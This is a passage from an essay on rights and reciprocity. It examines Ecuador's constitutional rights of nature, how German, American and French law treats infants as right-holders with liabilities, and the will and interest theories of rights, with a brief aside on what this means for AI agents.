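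The judges held that a predator that kills its prey as part of the food chain does not illegitimately violate the prey's right to life. A jaguar, for example, has a right that people not hunt it, with some exceptions, but it has no duty to spare monkeys. This is consistent with correlativity, because monkeys have claims against people and the State but not against jaguars.

The constitution's preamble complicates this by describing people as part of nature. If nature includes Ecuadorians, then some parts of the right-holder have duties. But the Court has held that nature's rights can also belong to a specific holder, such as a mangrove swamp or the Los Cedros forest. Article 83 imposes duties on Ecuadorians, so it does not apply to these holders.

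### The objection that these are only duties

A critic can accept the outcome of all three cases and still deny that nature has any rights. If article 71 said only that everyone must respect ecosystems and that anyone may sue over a violation, Cotacachi could have brought the same claim and won the same orders. On this view, Ecuador has created public duties to protect the environment, given everyone standing to enforce them, and called this arrangement "rights of nature".

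Parts of the Los Cedros judgment support the critic. The judges relied heavily on article 73, which sets out what the State must do and does not mention rights. They also accepted that the failure to consult the communities was enough to void the permit, so this part of the result did not depend on the forest having rights. The provincial court in Estrellita's case had taken the related position that the rights of nature belong to humanity.

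If the critic is right, Ecuador's environmental duties are like a motorist's duty to stop at a red light, which nobody in particular can claim as a right. Ecuador would then not be a counterexample to reciprocity, because reciprocity is a thesis about right-holders and this case would have none.

Defenders can first argue that nature has value in itself, whatever its use to human beings. According to the Constitutional Court of Ecuador, this is the central idea behind nature's rights, which are legal mandates and not just ideals. That value explains why the law should protect a forest that nobody uses, but it does not show that the protection has to be a right, since a duty could rest on the same value.

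The legal consequences are a better reply. Cotacachi used a procedure for protecting constitutional rights, and the Court held that judges may not dismiss such claims about nature as merely administrative. Officials must choose the interpretation of a law that most favours rights, including nature's. Restoration under article 72 is for the ecosystem itself, even if every human victim has already received compensation.

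The forest's rights also gave it protection that the right to consultation could not. The ministry could have corrected its mistake by consulting the communities properly and issuing a new permit. Even if most residents had objected, a higher authority could have approved the project, although the Court said this decision had to respect the precautionary principle. The judges banned mining in the forest regardless of any consultation because they found that the forest's own rights were at stake.

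The critic can rightly answer that a constitution could attach all of these consequences to a duty. But a duty to repair a forest for the forest's sake, regardless of what people have agreed to or received, is very close to a duty owed to the forest. Ecuador's law treats it as one, since article 83 requires people to respect "the rights of nature". A constitution cannot settle whether anyone can owe a duty to a forest, which is a question for theories of rights, such as the interest theory. The objection is weaker for Estrellita, because a monkey can be hungry or frightened, and it is natural to think that officials owed their duty to her.

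### Later rulings and attempts to change the constitution

The articles on nature are short, and their content comes mostly from the Constitutional Court's rulings, as *Los derechos de la naturaleza en la jurisprudencia de la Corte Constitucional* (Martínez-Moscoso, Alarcón-Peña and Sánchez Espinosa, 2023) found from cases on forests, bodies of water and wildlife. Even judges who disagree about particular cases have supported the idea that nature has rights. Judge Teresa Nuques Martínez dissented in Los Cedros, but two months later she was the reporting judge for the Estrellita judgment, which quotes Los Cedros with approval. In 2024 the Court recognised the rights of coastal marine ecosystems, and a judge in Quito ruled that the city had violated the Machángara River's rights by polluting it.

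The rights are harder to remove than those in an ordinary statute because Article 84 forbids any amendment that endangers constitutional rights. It would probably not protect them from a constituent assembly, which could write a new constitution without them. In a November 2025 referendum, more than 60 percent of voters rejected President Daniel Noboa's proposal for such an assembly, so the articles on nature stayed in force.

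In July 2025 Noboa merged the environment ministry into the ministry for energy and mines. This changed who carries out the State's duties to nature, and he did not need a new constitution to do it. The merger put the officials responsible for protecting Los Cedros in the same ministry as those responsible for mining.

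## What infants owe in law

An infant cannot obey a law, but she can owe tax and inherit debts, and in some countries she may have to pay for an injury she causes. People who cite infants as holders of rights without duties tend to overlook these liabilities. An infant normally has parents to act for her, and she may own property. Nature in Ecuador has no guardian and owns nothing, so nobody can collect money from it.

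### Capacity to hold rights and capacity to act

English-speaking lawyers often use "legal capacity" for two things, and German lawyers have a word for each. *Rechtsfähigkeit* is the capacity to hold rights and duties. *Geschäftsfähigkeit* is the capacity to change one's legal position by one's own acts, such as making a contract. *Rechts- und Geschäftsfähigkeit* (2018), a handout for German schools, is named after both terms.

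Under section 1 of the *German Civil Code* (Federal Ministry of Justice translation), Germany's main statute on private law, a human being gains legal capacity, the capacity to have rights and duties, when birth is complete. The baby does not have to understand anything or be likely to survive. If a father dies a month before his daughter's birth and she lives for an hour, she inherits from him, and her own heirs inherit from her.

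The second capacity comes in stages. Children under seven cannot make a valid contract, so if a six-year-old sells her bicycle to a neighbour, the sale is void even at a good price. Between seven and seventeen, a child can accept a legal benefit that carries no obligations and can spend pocket money, but needs a parent's consent for most other contracts. Full capacity comes at eighteen.

Until then, a legal representative, usually the parents, acts for the child. Suppose that Lena, aged three, inherits a flat from her grandmother, and her parents let it to a tenant. They sign the lease in Lena's name, which makes her the landlord. The tenant owes her rent, and she owes the tenant a flat fit to live in. Lena has gained a right and a duty without doing anything, and her parents must carry out the duty for her, for example by getting the boiler repaired if it breaks.

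A registered club is in much the same position. The German text of the Code uses *Rechtsfähigkeit* for both what a club gains on registration and what a baby gains at birth, and the club's board has the status of a legal representative. Te Pou Tupua has a similar role for the Whanganui River. A child's representatives, however, lose that role when the child becomes an adult. If Lena signs a contract at seventeen without her parents' consent and then turns eighteen, she can approve it herself, and her parents no longer have a say.

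### What an infant holds

Legislatures and courts treat infants as right-holders, although philosophers who tie rights to the capacity for choice deny that infants have any. Under section 823 of the German Code, anyone who intentionally or carelessly injures another person's life, limb, health, freedom or property must pay compensation, and "another person" includes an infant. Some protection begins before birth. If a careless driver kills a man whose partner is pregnant, the child can later claim from the driver the maintenance her father would have owed her.

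An infant can also own property. Her parents manage it, and the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation lists many restrictions on how they do so. They must normally give the family court an inventory if she inherits more than €15,000. They must invest her money sensibly and may not give it away, with small exceptions for moral duty and decency. If they buy furniture with her money, the furniture normally belongs to her. If they endanger her property, a court can demand accounts from them or stop them from managing it.

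One of these rules, however, lets parents use surplus income from a child's property to support themselves and any of her siblings under eighteen, if this is fair given everyone's finances. A rich baby in a poor family may therefore end up supporting the household, though her parents make that decision.

Infants can sue and be sued through a representative. In *Nielsen v. Bell* (Utah Supreme Court, 2016), a babysitter who was herself a minor sued a four-year-old boy. Her parents brought the case for her, and his parents defended it for him. The full opinion, on FindLaw, also mentions an earlier Utah ruling that parents cannot sign away a child's right to sue for future negligence. The Whanganui River has a comparable protection, since the planning authority must consider harm to the river even if Te Pou Tupua has consented to a project.

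### Taxes and inherited debts

Under German law, Lena owes tax on the rent from her flat because it is her income. Her parents must file the return and pay the tax out of the money they manage for her. If they deliberately file a false return, they, not Lena, commit the offence. Inheritance tax works the same way, since the person who inherits owes it, whatever her age.

American federal law likewise treats a child's investment income as the child's own, and a parent or guardian signs the return if the child is too young to sign. Above a certain amount, the law taxes this income at the parents' rate, so that wealthy parents cannot cut their tax bill by putting shares in a baby's name. Congress wrote the rule to influence parents' behaviour, though the child formally owes the tax.

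An heir can also inherit more debt than property, because under German law the dead person's debts pass to the heir together with the property. Suppose Lena's father dies and leaves her a house worth €200,000 and business debts of €350,000. Her mother can refuse the inheritance on her behalf, but only within a short time and normally only with the family court's approval. The approval requirement protects Lena from a parent who might refuse a good inheritance, but a parent can accept a bad one, or let the deadline pass, without asking the court.

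If nobody refuses the inheritance in time, Lena owes the debts. In a related case in 1986, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court objected that parents could run an inherited business in their children's names and leave them with unlimited debts at eighteen. Since 1999 a child has been able to limit her liability for inherited debts, and for debts her parents ran up in her name, to what she owns on the day she comes of age.

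These obligations are all liabilities, and Lena's mother could meet them from Lena's property without Lena doing anything. Infants can therefore owe something in law, and an infant with property is closer to the Whanganui River, which has tax bills and a fund, than to the Los Cedros forest.

### Harm caused by a small child

Compensation for an injury is a harder case, because an adult usually owes it for behaving badly. A court that makes an infant pay may therefore seem to be holding the infant to a duty of conduct. American, German and French courts have reached different answers.

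Most American states excuse very young children from liability for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of case law, sets the age limit at five, and Utah adopted that limit in *Nielsen v. Bell*. In that case, a boy aged four years and nine months threw a rubber toy dolphin at his babysitter. It hit an eye that had received a cornea transplant, and she lost all sight in that eye. She admitted that she had no evidence that his parents had been careless. The court decided that the boy was too young to be negligent, so she had no claim against him or his parents.

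The judges reasoned that children under five can hardly control their impulses or foresee the harm they might do, so negligence law is unlikely to deter them. They also thought it unseemly to put such a child through a trial, and doubted that an older child could testify about what he had understood years before. About a dozen other states set the limit at seven and presume that children between seven and fourteen are incapable of negligence unless someone proves otherwise. A few states have no fixed limit.

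One Utah judge dissented, arguing that, according to psychologists, children begin to plan and control their impulses at about three. He would have set the absolute limit at three and let experts testify about older children. He and the majority disagreed about the age, but both accepted that below some age a duty to take care has no point, because the child cannot use it to guide what she does.

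#### Garratt v. Dailey

The limit of five applies to negligence. American courts treat battery differently, defining it as intentionally causing a harmful contact with someone's body. The best-known case involves a boy only slightly older than the one in Utah. In July 1951 Brian Dailey, aged five years and nine months, was in Ruth Garratt's back yard when he moved a lawn chair that she was about to sit on. She fell and broke her hip.

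The trial judge first accepted Brian's account that he took the chair to sit on it himself, noticed Garratt, and tried to push it back under her in time. The judge found that Brian had not meant to hurt her or play a prank, and dismissed the claim. The Washington Supreme Court held in *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955) that this was not enough to clear him. Brian had committed a battery if he knew with substantial certainty, when he moved the chair, that Garratt would try to sit where it had been. Otherwise, he had done nothing wrong and owed nothing. The court sent the case back for a finding on what he knew.

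The trial judge then explained that he had thought the law did not treat infants as knowing the normal consequences of their acts. He reviewed the events again and found that Garratt, who had arthritis, had already begun slowly sitting down, and that Brian knew it. He ordered Brian to pay $11,000. The Washington Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Garratt v. Dailey* (1956).

Brian therefore had a duty of conduct and broke it, so a five-year-old is a poor example of a right-holder who owes nothing. But the duty depended on what Brian himself knew. A baby who pulls a chair over does not know that someone is about to sit on it, so she would not be liable under the Washington court's test. Other states set different limits on children's liability for intentional harm. In 1953 a California court held that a four-year-old who had pushed over a babysitter could be liable for battery, although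 he was too young to be liable for negligence. Ohio exempts children under seven from both kinds of claim.

#### Germany

Under section 828 of the German Civil Code, a child under seven is not responsible for damage she causes. Since 2002, the same has applied to children from seven to nine in accidents involving cars or trains, unless they caused the injury intentionally. In all other cases, children under eighteen are responsible only if they had enough insight to recognise their responsibility.

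Under the exception in Section 829, a person whom the law does not hold responsible must still pay if fairness requires it and the victim cannot get compensation from someone who had a duty to supervise. Fischer (2025), in *Billigkeitshaftung nach § 829 BGB*, explains that without this exception, someone injured by a small child would have to bear the loss alone, as after a natural disaster, even though they would know exactly who caused it.

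Section 829 was a compromise between drafters who wanted no such liability and drafters who wanted a much wider one. German courts apply it sparingly. They first ask whether a reasonable adult in the child's place would have been at fault, because a child should not have to pay where an adult would not. The child must also be considerably wealthier than the injured person, which is why lawyers call the section the "millionaires' paragraph". The judge then weighs the other circumstances, including how serious the injury is, and can award all or part of the loss, but must leave the child enough for her own reasonable maintenance.

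This liability is hard to describe as punishment for breaking a rule, because two children who do the same thing with the same understanding can get different results if one of them has a rich grandmother. An older school of thought required a kind of "natural" fault in the child, but Fischer reports that courts now judge the child's conduct by the standard of an imaginary adult.

#### France

French judges once thought that small children could not be at fault, since fault required an ability to tell right from wrong. Parents were liable only if the child was, so victims could go uncompensated. On 9 May 1984 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, abandoned the rule in four decisions of its full bench. According to mafr.fr's *Jurisprudence. Ass. Plén., 9 mai 1984*, the main reasons were that a victim suffers the same injury whatever the age of the person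 who caused it, and that it seemed unjust to deny the victim compensation when the child's parents had insurance.

French law makes people liable for damage done by things in their keeping, and the Cour de cassation applied this rule to a young boy in *Gabillet v. Noye* (1984). Eric Gabillet was sitting on an improvised see-saw with a stick in his hand when the see-saw broke. As he fell, the stick put out his friend's eye. The judges held that Eric was the keeper of the stick because he had the use, direction and control of it. They did not have to determine whether he had any judgement, despite his "very tender years".

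Another of the four decisions concerned a five-year-old girl who ran into the road and was killed by a car. The judges allowed compensation to be reduced for her own fault without asking whether she could understand the danger. By contrast, in a 1920 case about a girl of four years and ten months whom a motorist hit as she crossed a street, the Utah Supreme Court held that a child of that age could not be blamed for failing to appreciate the danger.

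Later changes have made both parts of the French approach less important. In 1985 Parliament gave victims under sixteen full compensation for injuries in road accidents, even if they were at fault, unless they deliberately sought the injury. Parents' liability has meanwhile become almost automatic. In 1997 the Cour de cassation ruled on a collision between a twelve-year-old cyclist and a motorcyclist, a case listed in Brena and Dercourt's *La responsabilité des parents du fait de leur enfant mineur*. After that ruling, parents could escape liability only by showing an unforeseeable and irresistible event or the victim's own fault, and good supervision was no defence. In December 2002 the full court added that the child need not be at fault (mafr.fr, 2011). In June 2024 it held that parents who share parental authority are both liable even if the child lives with only one of them, a decision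 called a new reversal in the title of a commentary in a Panthéon-Sorbonne course booklet.

A French claimant therefore no longer needs to prove that a toddler did wrong to recover from the parents' insurance. The 1984 judges had stretched the idea of fault to cover children who could not have known better, largely so that victims would be paid. French criminal law did not adopt this broader idea of fault, because its purpose is to punish. The commentary on mafr.fr points out that criminal organisations recruit children precisely because courts will not punish them.

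### A three-year-old with an inheritance

The three systems are easiest to compare on one set of facts. Suppose Lena's flat and savings are together worth 900,000 euros or dollars. Her father is watching her in a park. While he turns away for a few seconds to help another child, she lets go of a heavy toy cart at the top of a slope. It knocks over a gardener and breaks his wrist. The gardener loses 60,000 in wages and medical costs, and he has few savings and no insurance that covers the loss.

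In Utah the gardener cannot sue Lena for negligence because she is under five, and her wealth makes no difference. To prove battery, he would have to show that a three-year-old knew the cart was substantially certain to hit him. He can hold her parents liable only if he proves they were careless, so he will probably bear the loss himself.

In Germany Lena is not responsible under section 828. Her parents are liable unless they show that they supervised her properly or that the accident would have happened anyway. Fischer notes that courts let parents leave five-year-olds to play outside if they check on them every 15 to 30 minutes. A three-year-old needs closer attention, but a court could well accept that a father may look away for a few seconds. If it does, the gardener can claim against Lena under section 829. An adult who let a cart roll towards someone would have been careless, and Lena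 is far richer than the gardener, so the judge may order her to pay some or all of the 60,000. If the father had been asleep on a bench, he would normally have to pay instead of Lena.

In France the gardener can hold Lena liable as keeper of the cart, regardless of what she understood. He can also sue her parents, who cannot escape liability by proving they watched her carefully. He will probably sue the parents, because their household insurance is likely to pay.

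| Country | Is Lena liable? | Are her parents liable? | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Utah) | Not for negligence | Only if the gardener proves carelessness | The gardener |
| Germany | Yes, if fairness requires it | Not if they prove proper supervision | Lena, from her inheritance |
| France | Yes | Yes, almost automatically | The parents' insurer |

Even where Lena is liable, her parents or an insurer will pay, and she may never hear about it. The German and French rules determine who should bear a loss after an accident. They don't guide a three-year-old's behaviour, so they don't give her the kind of duty of conduct that O'Keefe and his co-authors have in mind for AI agents, which would have to read a rule and act on it.

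### The child's duties in the African charter

The African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child, which African governments adopted in 1990, explicitly gives children duties. Article 31 lists responsibilities to the family, society, the state and the international community. Children must work for the cohesion of the family, respect their parents and elders at all times, and help them when they need it. They must also serve their national community, strengthen African cultural values in a spirit of tolerance and dialogue, and contribute to African unity. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted a year earlier, has no such list.

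These are duties of conduct, such as respecting a grandmother, so nobody else can perform them by paying from the child's savings. A defender of reciprocity could cite the charter because it gives the same people both rights and duties, but it does not make any child's rights conditional on performing the duties. It defines a child as anyone under eighteen, and Article 31 makes the duties subject to the child's "age and ability". A sixteen-year-old can help a sick parent. A baby has the charter's rights too, but the article requires nothing from her yet because she has no relevant ability.

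German family law also gives children a duty that starts at nothing and grows as they do. Children who live with their parents and depend on them must help in the household or family business in a way that suits their strength and position in life. The duty has some legal effect, because parents can claim compensation for the lost services if someone injures a child who was giving such help.

### Future duties or present interests

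People commonly give two explanations for why infants have rights before they can have duties of conduct. The first is that they will have such duties later, so the law treats childhood as an early stage of an ordinary legal life and gives them their rights in advance. The second is that infants have interests now. A baby can be hungry, frightened or in pain, and this is reason enough to protect her, whatever she goes on to do.

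Both explanations give the same answer for most babies, but they give different answers for a person who will never be able to follow a rule. An example is a man of forty whose brain injury at birth left him with a severe and permanent cognitive disability. He has never had a duty of conduct that he could keep, and he never will.

German law treats him much as it treats Lena. He cannot make contracts because a lasting mental disturbance prevents him from choosing freely, and he is not responsible for harm he causes in that state, though section 829 can still require him to pay if fairness demands it. But he has had the capacity to hold rights since birth, so he can inherit and own property, a representative can sue for him, and section 823 protects his body as it protects anyone else's. The future-capacity explanation cannot account for these rights, because he will never be able to bear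 such duties. If something else justifies his rights, it probably justifies an infant's too.

American law exempts small children from liability for negligence, but courts generally hold adults with mental disabilities to the standard of an ordinary careful person. The man may therefore have to pay for an accident for which Lena would owe nothing, although she will later be able to take care and he will not. French law has also made people liable since 1968 for damage they cause while affected by a mental disorder. Neither country bases liability on a person's prospects of becoming responsible.

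A defender of the future-capacity explanation could say that the law gives rights to all human beings because most of them will have duties at some point, without checking each individual. This may be a fair description of section 1 of the German Code, which requires only a completed human birth. But it differs from the original explanation, because someone who will never have duties now has rights because of what other people can do. Some courts have used this argument when refusing rights to animals.

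One can also object to the comparison itself. Disability advocates have long opposed laws that treat disabled adults as permanent children, and the 2006 United Nations convention on disability rights requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Liebman lists people with minimal cognitive function among the groups whose personhood has caused controversy. The advocates' objection, however, is to taking decisions away from disabled adults, and it does not support the idea that their rights depend on duties.

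An infant's future as an adult explains some details of how the law treats her. Parents must preserve her property because she will later manage it, and German law limits her inherited debts at eighteen so that she does not begin adult life bankrupt. These rules would make less sense for someone who would never manage her own affairs. But they concern how best to protect her and don't explain why the law protects her at all.

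The two explanations have different implications for AI because they treat duties differently. If infants had rights because they will later bear duties, an AI agent that already bore duties would seem to have an even better claim to rights than a baby. But if infants have rights because of their present interests, an AI agent's claim depends on whether it has interests of its own, and giving it duties adds nothing. The case of the man with the brain injury is a good reason to prefer the second explanation. However, that explanation fits rivers badly, since a river cannot be hungry or afraid.

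## Whether infants and rivers hold rights at all

Anyone who believes in reciprocity can simply deny that babies, rivers and forests have rights. If a baby has no rights, and other people merely have duties to look after her, she is no more a counterexample to reciprocity than a painting that museum staff have a duty to guard. Critics of Ecuador's constitution can say this about forests, and some philosophers say it about babies.

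Whether infants and rivers hold rights depends on what a right is, even when a statute uses the word "right". Philosophers have two main theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* lists H. L. A. Hart among the defenders of the will theory, under which a right is control over someone else's duty. It lists Neil MacCormick and Joseph Raz among the defenders of the interest theory, under which a right protects an interest of its holder.

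### The will theory

Hart, a British legal philosopher, set out the will theory in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that having a right means having control over someone else's duty. If Ben owes Ann money, for example, she has a right to repayment because she can insist that he pay, give him another week or forgive the debt.

Hart was arguing against an older view, associated with Jeremy Bentham, that a person has a right whenever she stands to benefit from someone else's duty. *Philosophy of Law Fall 2024* (2024), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains his objection that if this view were correct, one could list everybody's duties, stop talking about rights, and lose nothing. Hart thought such a list would leave out the right-holder's choice. In his example, a man promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother. The mother benefits, but the friend holds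 the right because only the friend can release the man from the promise.

Notes from Pomona College give the example of a father who has duties to take care of his child. The child cannot control those duties, so on Hart's theory the child has no rights against him. Hart suggested that people who speak of the rights of babies or animals are perhaps making "an idle use" of the expression. In his view, parents still have a duty not to neglect a baby, but nobody holds a matching right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory also excludes people who are comatose or have severe mental disabilities from holding rights.

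### MacCormick's test case

The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick (1976), in *Children's Rights: A Test-Case for Theories of Rights*, used this consequence to argue against the will theory. He began with a claim he thought almost nobody could contest, that every child has from birth a right to care, nurture and, if possible, love, until she can look after herself. He meant primarily a moral right, though he added that British law by then recognised it too. The law of Republican Rome did not, and he took this as a moral failing of Roman law rather than evidence against the right.

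On the will theory, a baby's right to care can exist only if someone has the power to waive or enforce her parents' duty to provide it. But a baby cannot choose to release her parents from that duty, and neither morality nor law would accept the choice if she could. So one must either give up the will theory, as MacCormick did, or deny that babies have a right to care.

#### Guardians who exercise the control

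Will theorists usually reply that someone else can exercise the control for the child. If a careless driver injures a baby, her parents can sue in her name or settle the claim, much as she could if she were an adult.

MacCormick thought this reply failed for the duty he had chosen, because a baby's parents normally act for her and here they also owe the duty. A mother would have to demand milk from herself on her baby's behalf, or excuse herself from providing it. He could imagine a legal system in which nobody had the power to waive a parent's duty of care, and he saw no moral reason why anyone should have it.

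Public officials do have some power over parents. A court can move a neglected child to a foster family, for example. According to MacCormick, however, the court does not waive the parents' duty, because the parents may still face punishment for the neglect. It finds someone else to care for the child because the child cannot go without care. Officials also lack a creditor's freedom of choice. Ann can let Ben off on a whim, but a welfare officer who finds a starving baby has to help, even though the officer must judge how much help the baby needs.

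He also thought the reply had the explanation backwards. Legislatures give officials these powers because children have a right to care. If the right consisted only of these powers, nobody could cite it as a reason for creating them.

These answers don't address the case of the careless driver, because the parents really can choose whether to sue him. A will theorist could say that this power belongs to the child, and that her parents only hold it for her until she is an adult. German law fits this description quite well, because Lena can approve at eighteen a contract she signed at seventeen. On this modified theory, infants have many rights against strangers, but still no right to their parents' care.

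The modified theory may also count the Whanganui River as a right-holder. If control by a representative is enough, the river qualifies, because Te Pou Tupua can sue in its name. A will theorist could exclude the river by requiring that the represented party will one day take over control, but that requirement would also exclude the man with the permanent brain injury.

#### Protection without a right

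A will theorist can instead accept that babies have no right to care and say that their parents' duty to care for them protects them just as well, so nothing is lost by leaving rights out.

MacCormick answered that many kinds of reasons can support the claim that children ought to be well fed, but a reason for saying that they have a right to food has to concern the child's own good. The narrator of Jonathan Swift's satire *A Modest Proposal*, who recommends raising the children of the poor as food, would have a reason to say that children ought to be well fed. A more respectable reason is that healthy children grow into adults who contribute to the economy and stay out of prison. Neither reason could show that children have a right to food, just as nobody would say that turkeys have a right to corn so that they will be fat for Christmas.

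From this he argued more generally that saying every member of a group has a right to some treatment presupposes that the treatment is normally good for each of them, and important enough that withholding it would be wrong. He thought adults can usually waive their rights because liberal societies treat them as the best judges of their own good. Those societies don't treat small children that way, so a child can have a right that nobody may waive.

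This answers the charge of "idle use" well, since the word "right" marks a particular kind of reason for the duty. It does not refute a will theorist who agrees that parents must care for the baby for her own sake but uses the word "right" only when someone can waive the duty. The two sides then disagree mainly about a word. Winning that dispute would do little for a defender of reciprocity, who would already have conceded that the law can firmly protect someone for her own sake while requiring no conduct from her in return.

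#### Rights that come before duties

MacCormick also concluded that a right can exist before its correlative duty. He relied on a Scottish statute of 1964, under which children whose parent dies without a will immediately gain a right to what remains of the estate after certain prior claims. An executor has the duty to distribute it, but there may be no executor yet when the parent dies. A child who is old enough may become the executor, and then owes the duty partly to himself.

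A strict follower of Hohfeld could reply that, until the court appoints an executor, the children have only a legally secure expectation of payment, not a claim-right to it. Either way, the example concerns when the matching duty begins and who will have it, and doesn't support the idea that the children must owe something themselves.

### The interest theory and Feinberg's test

MacCormick's account is a version of the interest theory. Raz (1984), in *Legal Rights*, defines someone as having a right if an aspect of their well-being is a ground for holding another person to be under a duty. On this theory, a being that cannot make choices, obey rules or bear duties can still qualify for rights, so reciprocity is not part of the meaning of "right".

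The theory needs an account of what can have interests, and Feinberg (1974) supplied one in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*. He proposed that the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have, or can have, interests. One reason is that a right-holder must be able to have a representative, and nobody can represent something that has no interests. The other is that a right-holder must be able to benefit in its own person, and a thing without interests has no good of its own.

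In Feinberg's account, interests come from wants and aims, and a creature cannot want something without at least a rudimentary belief or expectation about it. The Taj Mahal has no beliefs or expectations and so wants nothing, which means its custodians cannot maintain it for its own sake. They have a duty to keep it in good repair, but they do so for the nation's pride and for people who love art.

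#### An infant

A newborn is a slightly awkward case for Feinberg, because she may not yet have the beliefs that wants require. He thought her ability to feel pain might be enough to give her an interest and a right. Her wants and aims also develop so quickly over the following months that adults can already protect the interests she will soon have. He saw an unborn child's property rights in the same way, as rights reserved for the child that lapse if the child dies before birth.

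This second argument relies on what the baby will want later in life, so it does not support the view that infants get their rights in exchange for later duties.

Feinberg reluctantly concluded from this test that a patient with irreversible brain damage who will never again be aware of anything has no interests, and so no rights, although other people may have good reasons to keep him alive. Most lawyers would say such a patient still has rights. Neither theory exactly matches the law's list of right-holders, but the interest theory fits the law's treatment of babies better than Hart's does.

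#### An animal

Feinberg agreed with Ross that animals cannot have duties, since people cannot reason with them or teach them their responsibilities. But he asked why this should disqualify them from having rights. The usual answer was that an animal cannot claim anything or start a lawsuit. A baby cannot do these things either, and lawyers do them for her.

Feinberg used the example of money left in trust for a dog. The trustee's job is to look out for the dog, which has appetites and simple purposes, and a trustee who embezzles the money deprives the dog of something. Feinberg also rejected the suggestion that laws against cruelty protect only the feelings of animal lovers, since cruelty upsets those people precisely because they think the animal deserves protection for its own sake. Estrellita, the woolly monkey in the Ecuadorian case, would easily pass his test.

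#### A river and an ecosystem

On Feinberg's account, a river cannot hold rights because it has no wants. He included a beautiful wilderness among his examples of "mere things". Polluting a river can harm the fish in it and the people who drink from it, but in his view it does not harm the river itself.

An ecosystem is harder to classify because it consists largely of living things. Feinberg considered plants separately for this reason. A tree grows according to its own nature, but saying that it needs sunlight does not show that it has interests. People also say that a car needs oil, though going without oil is not a misfortune for the car. When gardeners remove dead flowers to make a bush bloom again, they call the bush flourishing even though they have frustrated its tendency to produce seeds, so "flourishing" here reflects the gardener's interests rather than the bush's.

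He treated species similarly. An individual elephant has interests, but the species has none, because a collection has no wants or beliefs of its own. He still thought that people have a duty to future human beings to save endangered species. By the same reasoning, the monkeys in Los Cedros and later generations of Ecuadorians could have rights against a mining company, but the forest could not.

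One objection is that companies and states have rights but no feelings. Feinberg replied that these rights ultimately belong to individual people acting in official roles. One could try the same analysis on Te Awa Tupua, since the statute's fourth value includes communities among its elements. But the river's rights would then belong to people, who also have duties, so the river would not be an example of rights without duties.

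### Kurki's doubts about nature

Visa Kurki also accepts the interest theory, and argues that rivers and ecosystems cannot hold rights. Someone who breaks a duty to another party wrongs that party. According to Kurki, only sentient beings, those with experiences of their own, have a stake in what happens to them, so only they can be wronged. A guardian who steals a baby's inheritance wrongs the baby, but someone who neglects a plant he promised to water wrongs, at most, the plant's owner.

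He does not deny that the Whanganui statute is valid law or that it may be a good idea. He thinks it works like a trust or a foundation, with Te Pou Tupua managing a bundle of rights and duties, under the name Te Awa Tupua, for the sentient beings that depend on the river, considered as a group. If he is right, the river is not an example of rights without duties. The group is a mixed case because it includes townspeople, who owe many duties, and presumably animals, which owe none.

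Boot (2026), in *Rights of Nature*, likewise argues that rivers, mountains and ecosystems are not the sorts of things that can bear rights, and adds that appeals to nature's rights have typically failed in court. The Los Cedros judgment is a notable exception. Court outcomes affect how useful these laws are, but the argument that nature cannot have rights does not depend on them.

#### A good without feelings

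One reply to Kurki is that something can have a good of its own without feeling anything. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor argued that every living organism has such a good, because its activities all tend to keep it alive. Defenders of nature's rights can extend this idea to ecosystems. A forest regrows after a storm and recycles its nutrients, and article 71 of Ecuador's constitution protects these abilities. On this view, a mine that destroyed them would harm the forest itself.

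Taylor did not go this far, and Kurki doubts that Taylor's idea is enough even for plants. Flames and hurricanes also sustain themselves for a time, but nobody thinks that putting out a flame harms its interests in any sense that matters. Kurki borrows a distinction from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Petrol is good for a car because it helps the car to function. Food is good for a hungry dog in a further sense, because the dog experiences its own condition as good or bad. Rain is good for a tree only in a sense much closer to the way petrol is good for a car.

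A defender could answer that evolution shaped the parts of a tree to keep the tree alive, but did nothing similar for a hurricane. This distinction is reasonable, but it works better for trees than for ecosystems, whose members evolved mostly to keep themselves and their offspring alive, often by eating one another. It is also much harder to say what is good for an ecosystem as a whole than what is good for a hungry baby. If a lake slowly fills with silt and becomes a marsh and then a wood, one could describe the change as the ecosystem's destruction or as its normal development.

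#### Rights by decree

Another reply is that legal rights, unlike moral ones, exist wherever the law says they do. The legal theorist Michael Hartney holds that if a statute gives rights to trees, then trees have legal rights, whatever philosophers think. Supporters of this view often argue that if the law can make a person of a company, which nobody can see or touch, it can surely do the same with a river.

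*Can Nature Have Rights?* (IACL-AIDC Blog, 2022) adds the historical argument that the law once treated enslaved people as property, and women as the property of fathers or husbands, until abolitionists and suffragists won recognition of their rights. In 1972 Christopher Stone expected his proposal to sound strange too, but he insisted that it was "neither fanciful nor devoid of operational content" (quoted in Pain and Pepper, *Can Personhood Protect the Environment?*).

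The history of extending rights to enslaved people and women is a good reason not to dismiss an idea because it sounds odd. But these people had interests all along, and the law wrongly ignored them. The dispute about rivers is over whether they have interests at all.

Kurki answers the argument from decree by distinguishing the work of judges from that of legal theorists. A judge has to work out what a statute requires, and may need to speak as if the river were a person to do so, but a theorist explaining the arrangement need not. For example, a German commercial rule treats a buyer who fails to return goods in time as having accepted them, and judges apply it without believing that every such buyer really accepted anything. Kurki also imagines a corrupt elite that registers a "Great Spaghetti Monster" as a legal person, appoints itself the monster's representative and collects public money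 in its name. The payments would be legally real, but no sensible observer would conclude that the monster had rights.

He thinks companies are a poor comparison for rivers. If "company" means only a bundle of rights and duties, its existence does not show that a river can hold such a bundle. If "company" means an organised group of people, its existence shows that groups of people can hold rights, but such groups resemble individual people far more than a river does.

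The argument from decree still supports severability better than it supports the other conclusions people use it for, because severability is a thesis about what the law can do. Ecuador's judges stopped a mining project in the name of a forest without imposing any duties on the forest. Kurki could accept those legal effects and dispute only the description. A legislature can therefore write such a law, but a baby is a better example of a being to whom others really owe something and which owes nothing back.

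### Holding rights and being a person

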